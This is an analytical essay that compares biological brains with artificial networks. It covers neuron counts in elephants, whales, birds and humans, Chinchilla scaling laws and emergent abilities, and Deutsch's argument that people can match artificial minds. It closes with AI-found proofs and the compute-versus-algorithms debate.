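*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as a person's but has only a third as many neurons. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, contains 97.5 percent of the elephant's neurons. These neurons may help the elephant use its trunk or communicate by very low sounds.

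This result fits the idea that cortical neurons determine intelligence, but only after the team revised that idea. They had earlier proposed that the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together was the best guide to a species' abilities. Elephants have about three times as many of these neurons as people. Leaving out the cerebellum may well be right, but a measure that researchers adjust after seeing the data deserves less confidence than one that predicted the data.

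### How many neurons does a whale have?

Pilot whales could be a counterexample even to the revised idea. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that ten pilot whales had an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. That is about twice the human number. The team used stereology, which involves counting cells in small, randomly placed samples of thin tissue slices and scaling up to the whole neocortex.

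Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, argue that such estimates are far too high. They broke down half of a minke whale's brain, counted the nuclei, and estimated that the whole cortex had 3.2 billion neurons, whereas stereology had given 12.8 billion for a minke whale. The lower figure is about what one would expect if whale brains followed the same scaling rule as those of their relatives on land, such as giraffes. That rule predicts around 3 billion for a pilot whale.

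They blame the higher figures on sampling too little tissue. The earlier minke study had counted at most 215 neurons per brain. But sparse sampling should make some estimates too low and others too high, and all ten pilot whales came out between 29 and 46 billion. Sampling noise alone seems unlikely to produce a twelvefold error in the same direction every time. However, the recount matches a pattern across dozens of mammals, and its estimate for other brain cells roughly agrees with the stereological one. The lower figure seems more likely, but it rests on one minke whale, and nobody has recounted a pilot whale.

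Even with an accurate count, we would not know how much each neuron does. Minke whale neurons have fewer branches and fewer sites for receiving signals than giraffe neurons, and they may use much of their energy to produce heat.

### What crows and parrots show

Birds provide the strongest evidence against judging minds by brain size. In one test of self-control, an animal learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. It then has to do the same with a transparent tube, instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. Ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains are more than 25 times larger (Chappell, 2016, *Bird brains*). Birds with larger brains tended to score better than other birds, but brain size could not explain the differences between birds and primates.

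Neuron density is part of the explanation. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* cites a count showing that parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Some have as many neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex, as some primates do. Their neurons are small and close together, which may also let signals arrive sooner. Neurons in an elephant's cortex are 10 to 40 times larger than in other mammals and farther apart.

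However, neuron density doesn't fully explain the ravens' performance. With twice the density but less than a twenty-fifth of the brain mass, a raven would have less than a tenth as many neurons as a chimpanzee. The gap is probably smaller in the pallium, which contains a larger share of a bird's neurons, but it seems unlikely to disappear. So either ravens use each neuron more effectively, or the tube test doesn't require many neurons.

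The tube test isn't a general measure of intelligence. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) reports that parrots have mostly done badly at it, but that an African grey parrot called Griffin would wait up to 15 minutes to get more nuts. A ranking based on the test would miss that ability.

Wiring differs between species too. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* (Gutiérrez-Ibáñez, Iwaniuk and Wylie, 2018) reports that parrots have an unusually large relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum. Primates also have an enlarged connection between the corresponding regions, but it runs through a different part of the brain. Parrots and primates, both known for their intelligence, therefore seem to have evolved similar circuits separately. This suggests that the circuit may contribute to their intelligence, but a correlation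 across species can't show how much.

### Is a human a scaled-up chimpanzee?

A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and about two and a half times as many in the cortex. Some neuroscientists think this may be the main difference between the two. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that human brains follow the same rules as other primate brains, with the mass expected for their number of neurons and a normal balance between the cortex and other regions. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes the resulting view that a human brain is a linearly scaled-up primate brain, and that people may be cleverer simply because they have more neurons. If so, hardware limited our ancestors' abilities until they found enough food energy to run a larger brain.

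This would support premise 3. It is also close to Bostrom's argument that small changes in brain volume and wiring led from apes to humans, except that it leaves out wiring.

The anatomical evidence is weaker than it looks, because a brain could acquire a new way of learning without changing the relationship between its mass and its number of neurons. People also differ greatly in neuron number. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies in which counts for the human cortex ranged from 7.2 to 32 billion. Some of that range reflects differences in method. But if the lowest counts are even roughly correct, some people have human minds despite having only about as many cortical neurons as a gorilla.

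Deutsch's view is that an ape's brain could run a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons. This is nearly the opposite of the scaling view, because it attributes the difference between ape and human minds to their algorithms. The two explanations are hard to separate because evolution changed the brain's size and organisation over the same few million years. Nobody can carry out the experiment Deutsch imagines, and there is no chimpanzee with 86 billion neurons and normal chimpanzee wiring to compare with humans.

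Whichever of these explanations is right, culture accounts for much of what people achieve. People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but no writing, mathematics or metal tools. The difference comes from knowledge that later generations discovered and passed on. Comparing a chimpanzee with an engineer therefore overstates the contribution of the engineer's brain, because the engineer also draws on the work of thousands of other people.

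But culture cannot be the whole explanation, since chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned to speak or read as children do. Something about the human brain lets it absorb culture. That might be its additional neurons, a difference in how it learns, or both, if that way of learning only works in a large brain.

### Scaling laws for artificial networks

Researchers can train the same kind of network at many sizes, which nobody can do with brains. The results follow *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how well a network will perform from its size and the amount of data it trains on. The best-known is

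L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the next token in text it has not seen.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A and a describe how much loss comes from the network's limited size, and how quickly it falls as N grows.
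- B and b do the same for limited training data.

The *reducible loss* is L − E, the part that more parameters and data can remove. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the constants:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 6 × N × D in total. With ten times the compute, a developer can therefore make the product of N and D ten times larger. By this formula, the loss falls most if the network becomes 2.8 times larger and trains on 3.5 times as much data. Both reducible terms then shrink by the same factor:

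2.8^−0.34 ≈ 3.5^−0.28 ≈ 0.70

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining reducible loss by about 30 percent, so halving the loss takes about 90 times the compute. Returns diminish steeply, but the formula has no size at which they stop.

The constants in this fit turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors confirmed, and rounding had made the published formula less accurate still. The corrected version is

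L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2085/D^0.37

With these constants, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34 percent, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute. The original formula implied that a network should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the team's other two methods gave about 20. The corrected formula also gives about 20. A separate check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), found that the key results hold under three ways of counting parameters.

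### The Chinchilla experiment

Before 2022, developers mostly spent additional compute on larger networks. They were following Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who had concluded that with ten times the compute, a network should be 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed that conclusion partly to Kaplan's team using the same training schedule for short and long runs, which made the short runs look worse than they needed to.

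To test its 2022 formula, DeepMind trained a network called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data. The contributions to the loss in this table were calculated from the formula with its unrounded constants.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
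| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Total reducible loss | 0.274 | 0.227 |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 60.0 percent | 67.6 percent |

Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the exam's 57 subjects and lower in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On a separate set of 62 tasks, it averaged 65.1 percent, compared with Gopher's 54.4. It also cost much less to run.

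The table shows why Gopher's size was largely wasted. About 80 percent of its reducible loss came from limited data, so even an infinitely large network trained on the same text could have removed only the other 20 percent. Using ten times the compute, all of it for more parameters, would have cut the reducible loss by only about a tenth. Under the corrected formula, limited data contributes less to Gopher's loss, but still more than twice as much as limited size.

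The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla's training also used a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and stored the parameters more precisely, and tests on a smaller network showed that these changes helped too. But in a smaller-scale comparison at equal compute, a network of 2.8 billion parameters also beat one of 4.7 billion. Together with the hundreds of other training runs, this result makes it very likely that most of Chinchilla's advantage came from the data.

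Developers now often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the finished model. A smaller network that trains for longer can be the better choice if millions of people will use it. The size of a commercial model therefore depends partly on costs and is a poor guide to its abilities.

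### New abilities or fewer errors?

Reducing loss only matters if it makes a network better at something people care about. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent* abilities, such as multi-step arithmetic, which small models lacked and larger ones had. If size alone produces abilities that smaller minds lack completely, then scaling does more than improve existing abilities.

Sceptics replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a network has to give a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 percent accuracy per digit it will succeed 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it will succeed 90 percent of the time. Plotting only fully correct answers therefore makes steady improvement in per-digit accuracy look like the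 sudden appearance of an ability.

More recent work suggests that scoring only partly explains the sharp jumps. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which they remained even when researchers used smoother measures. Performance on a difficult task stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, then improved steadily. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models, so such changes don't require enormous scale.

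Abilities also seem to follow loss more closely than size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that two models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even if one has far more parameters. If an ability appears at a certain loss, a larger network is only one way to reach it. A developer could also use more data or an algorithm that learns more from the same data.

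Alternatively, scale may improve one general skill, which then makes many others appear. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes an argument that larger models predictably get better at learning from examples in a prompt, and that later training helps them follow instructions. A model that suddenly succeeds at a new task may simply have become good enough to work out the task from the examples.

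The definition of emergence is also a problem. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that an ability counts as emergent only if smaller models lack it. If developers had built only large models, nobody would know which of those models' abilities were emergent, even though the models would be the same.

The difference between gaining new abilities and making fewer errors matters less than it first seems when judging whether a larger mind is better. A network that gets 99 percent of digits right can do sums that were practically impossible for one that gets half of them right, even if accuracy rose smoothly between those levels. But smooth improvement could come from memorising more cases, while some jumps may happen when a network learns a general method that works on cases it has never seen. Learning a general method would be a much more important change, but a test score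 alone is often not enough to tell the two apart.

### Separating size from everything else

Size predicts ability better among brains or networks of similar design than across different designs. Larger-brained birds did better than smaller-brained birds at the tube test, and larger networks predict text better than smaller ones trained in the same way. But a raven matched a chimpanzee on the tube test despite having a much smaller brain, and Chinchilla outperformed a network four times its size. A designer can therefore expect some benefit from enlarging a network if everything else stays the same, but the relative sizes of a network and a human brain are weak evidence of which is more capable.

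Comparisons of brains are especially poor at isolating the effect of hardware, because none of the studies could vary brain size alone. Species with larger brains also differ in their wiring, bodies, social lives and length of childhood. People with larger brains may also differ in health, upbringing, or genes that affect more than brain volume.

Researchers who train networks can come much closer to isolating the effect of size, since they can hold the data and the algorithm fixed and vary only the network's size, N. But developers who use compute efficiently increase size and data together, so it is hard to tell which of them helped. For example, *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the same formula to two sets of Wikipedia training runs that combined size and data in different ways. The constant that governs the effect of size,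 A, was about 4.3 million for one set and 239 for the other.

Compute is not purely a measure of hardware in these experiments either, because the formula assumes that suitable data exists. The 30 percent improvement from ten times the compute includes the benefit of training on 3.5 times as much text. Without that text, a larger machine can still train a larger network, but the term B/D^b does not shrink.

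## Could people gain the same hardware advantages?

Faster chips make artificial minds superior only if people can't use the same chips to improve their own thinking. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch 2019), David Deutsch called it a fallacy to worry about artificial minds because they could run on ever better hardware. He argued that the same technology will speed up human thought. He also thinks that no artificial mind will ever understand anything that people couldn't.

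### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch made the argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, and gave a compact version in his interview with Patel. It has four steps and a conclusion:

1. A brain is a universal computer, which means that it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. Hardware can therefore limit a brain's thinking in only two ways, through its speed and its memory.
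3. People can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that computer, or the technology behind it, to think just as fast.
4. People are already universal explainers, so their software doesn't rule out any explanation either.
5. Therefore no artificial mind can have a wider range of understanding than people have.

Anyone who can follow written instructions can carry out a program by hand, one operation at a time, with enough paper and patience. Strictly speaking, a universal computer needs unlimited memory, which neither brains nor laptops have. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch said that his own computer only approximates a universal machine, but behaves exactly like one as long as it stays within its limits.

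One objection to the second step is that some thoughts might need special hardware. Perhaps love or mathematical insight depends on a particular part of the brain, and a mind without that part could never have it. Deutsch replied that any such part is connected to the rest of the brain by electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device could compute which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, and the rest of the brain would respond as it would to the real part. Someone born without the part could have the device fitted and then feel love. This is a good answer if a computer can reproduce what the part does, but most opponents of premise 2 of the hardware argument would deny that it can. Deutsch's answer also means that "people" in his conclusion includes people with hardware that no one has yet built.

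### The same range at different speeds

Universality concerns what a machine can eventually compute. Suppose that forecasting tomorrow's weather takes 10^15 arithmetic operations. A modern AI chip could finish in about half a second. A person could run the same program by hand, but at one operation per second it would take about 32 million years, so only the chip could produce the forecast in time.

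Deutsch accepts this. He told Patel that the problems we can solve are limited by speed, and that we couldn't finish many versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) within the age of the universe. He claims that speed and memory are the *only* differences, and that technology can remove them. If it can't, or takes a long time, artificial minds keep every advantage that speed gives them, despite universality.

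In the dialogue with Deutsch, the psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out that a universal machine can in theory converse in any language, drive a car and change a baby, but knowing this hardly helps an engineer build one that does. Deutsch agreed and said that the main thing missing was the knowledge. A universal machine, like a brain, comes with hardly any of the programs it could run.

### Can a mind be closed to an idea?

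The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that our brains may be unable to understand some aspects of reality, just as a chimpanzee's brain cannot understand quantum theory. The philosopher Colin McGinn called this *cognitive closure*. A mind is closed to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts would let it grasp that property, and McGinn thought that human minds may be closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

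Deutsch answered Rees in a passage reprinted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of his book. He argued that if "capacity" means speed and memory, computers can make up the shortage, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If it means something that automation could never fix, Rees is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained. Deutsch called this "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural", because anyone could invent a realm that only superhumans understand, and we would have no more reason to believe in it than in the Greek gods.

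The second half of this answer is weak. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. It has an explanation that they can't grasp, and people might be in the same position with some other theory. To rule this out, Deutsch needs a reason to think that people have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees haven't, and that there is no higher one. In his book, he guessed that all the abilities of a universal explainer arrived in humans in one jump. He admitted that there could be other levels, but assumed there weren't because he knew of no plausible argument for them.

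His guess that an ape's brain could run a human mind makes the problem worse. In the podcast interview *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), he said he thought chimpanzees had enough memory but lacked the knowledge of how to learn a language. If he is right, a chimpanzee's hardware could already support an understanding of quantum theory, which the chimpanzee still lacks. Universal hardware is therefore not enough to give a mind universal understanding. A human brain might likewise be able to run a program with a wider range of understanding than any human mind has, without people being aware of it.

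Several commenters in the online discussion made similar objections. One pointed out that we can't wipe and reload a brain the way we can a computer, so inborn structures for language or perception might limit us permanently. Another said that with unlimited time and an endless notebook, they could probably compute a certain value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, but that this had little to do with understanding the result. A person can follow every step of a program without knowing what it is for.

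But people's failure to understand something is poor evidence that they can't. Harris asked Deutsch to imagine a world of seven billion people, none of whom could begin to understand the work of Alan Turing, the founder of computer science. Deutsch replied that something like this had been true for almost all of human existence, because people had the capacity for science but lived in cultures that suppressed new ideas. Even if he is wrong about those cultures, an observer 50,000 years ago might have wrongly concluded that humans were incapable of understanding mathematics.

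There is no good proof that people can understand everything, and no known example of anything explainable that they can't understand. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* calls it delusional to hope, as Deutsch does, that science will keep making the world more comprehensible, but the evidence doesn't support such a confident claim.

### Why do people differ so much?

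Patel asked how people could all be universal explainers when their abilities differ so widely. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of Americans were at the lowest level of literacy and couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have invented the theory of quantum computing, as Deutsch did.

Deutsch replied that brain damage can prevent someone from learning to read, but that a problem affecting 24 percent of a population must be a software problem. He compared the people affected with an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives, forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never expected or wanted to speak. Someone who can't read a driving licence might similarly have to learn much of an unfamiliar culture, including its habits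 of logic, before quantum computing made sense.

Patel then said that, in twin studies, the IQ scores of identical twins adopted by different families have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly what you would get by testing the same person on two different days. Deutsch suggested that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. Twins who look or behave alike might receive similar treatment even in different homes. Patel objected that adoptive parents would have to respond reliably to a trait that researchers have failed to find. Deutsch said that parents unconsciously take in a huge amount of information about their children.

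Patel's argument is stronger here, because an unknown trait could explain almost any result, and an influence of genes on learning is the simpler explanation. But genes could have a large influence without refuting Deutsch. If everyone could eventually understand quantum computing, but some people learned much faster because of their genes, twins would still have similar scores. Deutsch also accepts that software can be partly genetic, but says it can still be changed.

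Nobody can test, however, whether a person would "eventually" understand a subject. The theory of universal explainers might be true of a slow learner who would need 200 years to master quantum computing, but that person would still die without understanding it.

### Adding hardware to a brain

The third step in Deutsch's argument is that people can extend their own speed and memory. This is the most practical step and the easiest to check. Patel doubted that anyone could easily expand a brain's speed and memory. Harris had the same worry, and said that if artificial minds thought a million times faster than people, they could do 20,000 years of thinking in a week.

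Deutsch had two replies. The first was that those minds would do one year of thinking before they did 20,000, and after that year they would want to take us along with them. This doesn't help much, because at a million times human speed a year of thinking takes 32 seconds. His better reply was that slower machines will come first, and by the time anyone can build a mind a million times faster than ours, people will be using similar technology as add-ons to their brains. Harris asked what would happen if building a superhuman AI was easier than working out how to connect one to neurons. Deutsch thought that was a bit implausible.

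So far, Harris's order of events looks more likely. AI systems already write tens of times faster than people speak, while the best brain implants are beginning to restore lost abilities. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) describes Casey Harrell, who lost his speech to the nerve disease ALS. An implant now turns his attempts to speak into a synthetic voice, and he can talk for up to twelve hours at a stretch.

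In September 2026 the neurotechnology company Paradromics announced that the first person with its implant had used it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone in words she chose herself. The device picks up speech-related activity on hundreds of channels, far fewer than the brain's billions of neurons, and a computer outside her body turns that activity into words. In October the company reported more than four years of stable recordings from similar electrodes in two sheep. Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that the most advanced companies are only now moving from early feasibility studies to the larger trials that regulators require.

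These speech implants carry information out of the brain. They don't add memory or make anyone think faster. Paradromics says on its *Platform* page that its technology has a rate of more than 200 bits per second, 20 times as fast as any other implant, which puts the others at about 10. The 200 figure is probably how much the electrodes can pick up, not how much anyone has deliberately communicated, since it is about five times the rate of ordinary speech. If Zheng and Meister are right that people make deliberate choices at around 10 bits per second, a faster connection would be idle most of the time.

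Better implants might do some of a person's thinking, but the neurons doing the rest would still limit the overall speed. Suppose an implant does its share instantly, while the neurons work at their usual pace and the two have to take turns. To think a thousand times faster, the person would have to move 99.9 percent of their thinking out of their neurons.

Memory is more promising, because extra storage doesn't have to replace anything. Deutsch told Harris that if an alien's idea took up a terabyte and our brains could hold only 100 gigabytes, we could simply enhance our brains. But people run short of working memory rather than storage. An implant that enlarged working memory would have to interact closely with the brain's existing circuits, and nobody knows how to build one.

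### Copying the brain instead

A brain emulated in software would not be limited by slow biological neurons. It could move to faster chips as they became available, just as any other artificial mind could.

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire research consortium published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Emulating a brain also requires knowing how strongly each synapse acts and how the synapses change as the animal learns, which a wiring diagram doesn't fully record.

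If emulation becomes possible, it would support Deutsch in one way, because a human mind would then have the speed, storage and ease of copying that the hardware argument reserves for machines. *Superintelligence 27*, another part of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, suggests that emulations might not be qualitatively much better than humans, only faster and more numerous. However, a person who was still alive after being emulated would gain nothing, because they would still think at their old speed. The copy is also an artificial mind, so if emulations outperformed everyone with a biological brain, people would hardly be keeping up with artificial minds.

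### Does using a computer count?

People already extend their minds with tools. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that "my pencil and I are more clever than I", and describes writing and tallying as early forms of assisted thought. If a laptop counts as part of its owner's mind, human minds have benefited from better computer hardware for decades.

Whether an external tool should count depends on what the person is trying to gain. A tool is as good as an implant for getting a result. An engineer with a simulation program can design a safer bridge than one without, wherever the arithmetic happens. But the location matters a great deal for understanding. One commenter on Deutsch's book argued that Einstein's pencil made him cleverer because the important results ended up back in his brain, where he could reason with them further. If they had stayed on the paper, the understanding would have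 belonged at most to Einstein and his pencil together.

The proof of the four-colour theorem is an intermediate example. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them. Mathematicians can understand why checking these cases is enough, but they rely on the computer to check them.

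Deutsch's comparison also fits newer tools less well, because an AI system can decide what to write and a pencil can't. If someone asks an AI system for a proof and reads only the last line, the system has done the thinking, and the person is more like its client than an enhanced thinker. The same commenter accepted that a brain gradually merged with better hardware could come to understand anything. But that future person might not be able to explain it to their present self, just as an adult couldn't explain to a kindergartner how an abstract branch of algebra applies to semiconductors.

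### An AI proof that people understood

A result announced in November 2026 makes it possible to compare how fast an AI system found something with how well people could follow it. In 2009, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published a conjecture about quantum computers. For some problems, a quantum computer needs to look at its input exponentially fewer times than an ordinary computer. The best-known examples depend on a hidden pattern in the input. Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to know whether such an advantage was possible for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, which hardly ever contain a pattern.

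They turned this into a question about polynomials. After a quantum computer has looked at its input *T* times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2*T*. The *influence* of a bit is the change in the polynomial when the bit flips, squared and then averaged over all inputs. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) gives an example with four bits, here called *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*:

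0.1 + 0.5*z* + 0.2*wx* + 0.1*y*

Flipping *z* always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *w* changes the value by 0.2, but only when *x* is 1, which is half the time, so the influence of *w* is 0.02. The influence of *x* is also 0.02, and that of *y* is 0.01.

The conjecture was that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a substantial influence, however many bits there are. If so, an ordinary computer can simulate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, working out the polynomial that remains, and repeating until the value hardly varies. This takes more reads than the quantum computer needs, but not exponentially more.

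Experts worked on the conjecture for years and proved only special cases. Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, then ran its research system on the problem, using copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system produced a complete proof on the third day of the run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

Four researchers, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, went through the proof and understood it. They had written their own exposition for other experts by the time of Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), two days after PSI's announcement. PSI had told Aaronson about the proof several weeks earlier, so the four may have had weeks to study it.

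This fits Deutsch's claim about range, since people could follow the system's proof even though nobody had found one in 17 years. According to PSI, the proof builds on earlier work by human mathematicians. Aaronson thought people would very likely have found a proof themselves given some more years.

However, one proof that people understood can't show that they would understand every other. Aaronson, whose name is on the conjecture, had not yet understood this one when he wrote about it. It was also an easy test of the claim, because people had posed the question and developed many of the ideas in the proof, and the four readers had proved a special case of the conjecture only that August. If there are ideas that human minds can't grasp, they are unlikely to turn up in the answer to a question that humans already knew how to ask.

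The difference in rate is striking, but comparing three days with 17 years does not measure thinking speed, because the mathematicians had other work to do and PSI's system ran several copies of the model, perhaps a great many. Hardware also does not fully explain the result, since a much older model would probably have failed on the same machines however long it ran.

Reading a proof was also much faster than finding one, which helps people keep up as long as there aren't too many proofs to read, but by late November there were too many. On 24 November, soon after AI proofs of several other famous conjectures, OpenAI posted proofs that settled two old questions about the fastest ways to multiply matrices and to compute Fourier transforms. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that it might take people years to understand the solutions, although he was already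 willing to assume that they were correct. A Lean certificate can establish that a theorem is true before anyone knows why it is true.

If an AI system produced a major proof every three days and experts in the field needed three weeks to absorb each one, the experts would fall six proofs further behind every three weeks, even if they could understand all of them.

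## Which do researchers think is scarce: compute, knowledge or algorithms?

PSI's system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in three days. To do this, it needed fast machines, a large store of mathematics, and a way of learning that could use both. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about which of these was holding back general intelligence. They disagree partly because the word "bottleneck" can describe two different situations.

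### Scarce or missing?

A bakery has flour for 60 loaves a day and an oven that can bake 100. Flour is *scarce*, because adding flour would help more than adding anything else. If the bakery then buys flour for 200 loaves, oven space becomes scarce, although the oven hasn't changed.

Now suppose that the baker has never heard of yeast. With more flour and a bigger oven, the bakery makes more flatbread every month, but no amount of either will make a loaf that rises. The baker can't tell from the accounts that yeast is missing, because flatbread sales keep growing without it.

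A researcher who says that AI needs more compute and one who says that it needs a new idea may both be right, because more compute might be the quickest way to improve today's systems even if those systems can never become generally intelligent. The two claims need different evidence. Records of spending and performance can show that something is scarce. To show that something is missing, a researcher has to name something that existing methods will never achieve, and the claim fails if they achieve it.

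### Moravec and the wait for cheap computers

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves about as fast as its researchers' computers do. Many of his colleagues thought human-level AI was centuries away, because fifty years of work had barely produced the intelligence of an insect. He replied that the field had stalled for thirty of those years. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program ran at around 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) throughout. Funding had shrunk and the number of research groups had grown, so as computer prices fell, researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

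After 1990, the computing power available to each AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS (million instructions per second) by 1998. Programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across country. In 1996 a theorem prover running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer solved an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. Chess programs had improved all along, which Hans Moravec took as support for his view that progress depends on computing power, because computer companies had always lent chess programmers their best machines.

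Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^14 instructions per second and predicted from this that home computers would match it before 2030. Home hardware had roughly reached that level by 2022, when the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, went on sale for $1,599. It performs about 8 × 10^13 operations per second. Moravec also expected machines to master chess and theorem proving well before movement and hand-eye coordination, and that order has held up.

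However, an earlier version of his forecast failed. In a 1988 book, he predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2005, but human-level AI did not follow. His 1998 paper partly answers this by arguing that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. Researchers need computers cheap enough to experiment on. But that means compute helps people find algorithms without guaranteeing when they will find them.

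### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), made the best-known argument for compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped at first. Then progress levelled off, and a simpler method that could use far more computation overtook them. He thought the underlying cause was the falling price of computation. Because a research project lasts only a few years, researchers tend to treat their computing power as fixed, so human knowledge looks like the only way to do better.

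In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton recommended that researchers look for search and learning algorithms, because both kinds keep improving as compute grows. A researcher who discovered a much better general learning method would be following his advice, though readers often take him to claim that algorithms don't matter.

His prediction has held up well. Nobody wrote rules of grammar for today's language models or rules of proof for PSI's system. In early 2026, the economics website Econlib published a reappraisal that agreed with him about the direction but argued that scaling (using larger networks, more data and more compute) would probably not lead to superintelligence by itself. It cited limits on energy and data, and the role of the people who rate models' answers during training. Language models follow his advice only in part. He wanted agents that "can discover like we can", not agents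 that contain what we have already discovered, but a language model begins by training on an enormous amount of human writing.

A researcher's view of what is scarce can also change over a career. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, recalled in May 2024 that progress around 2011 had seemed limited mainly by algorithms, and that he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. The paper on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, changed his mind by showing that one kind of network improved at a wide range of tasks just by being made larger. By 2024 he knew exactly how he would use ten times the compute, and would then have asked for more. He added that this need for more compute might not last forever.

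### Cotra's forecast from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to turn the case for compute into a date. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main method multiplied three quantities:

training compute = FLOP per second of thought × seconds of thought per example × number of examples

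Estimates of the brain's computing power suggested how fast a brain-sized network would need to run, and the behaviour of neural networks suggested how many examples it would need. The length of each example was the hardest to guess. If a network runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and learns from ten trillion examples, training takes 10^28 FLOP when each example lasts one second. If the network must run for an hour before it gets useful feedback, training takes 3,600 times as much.

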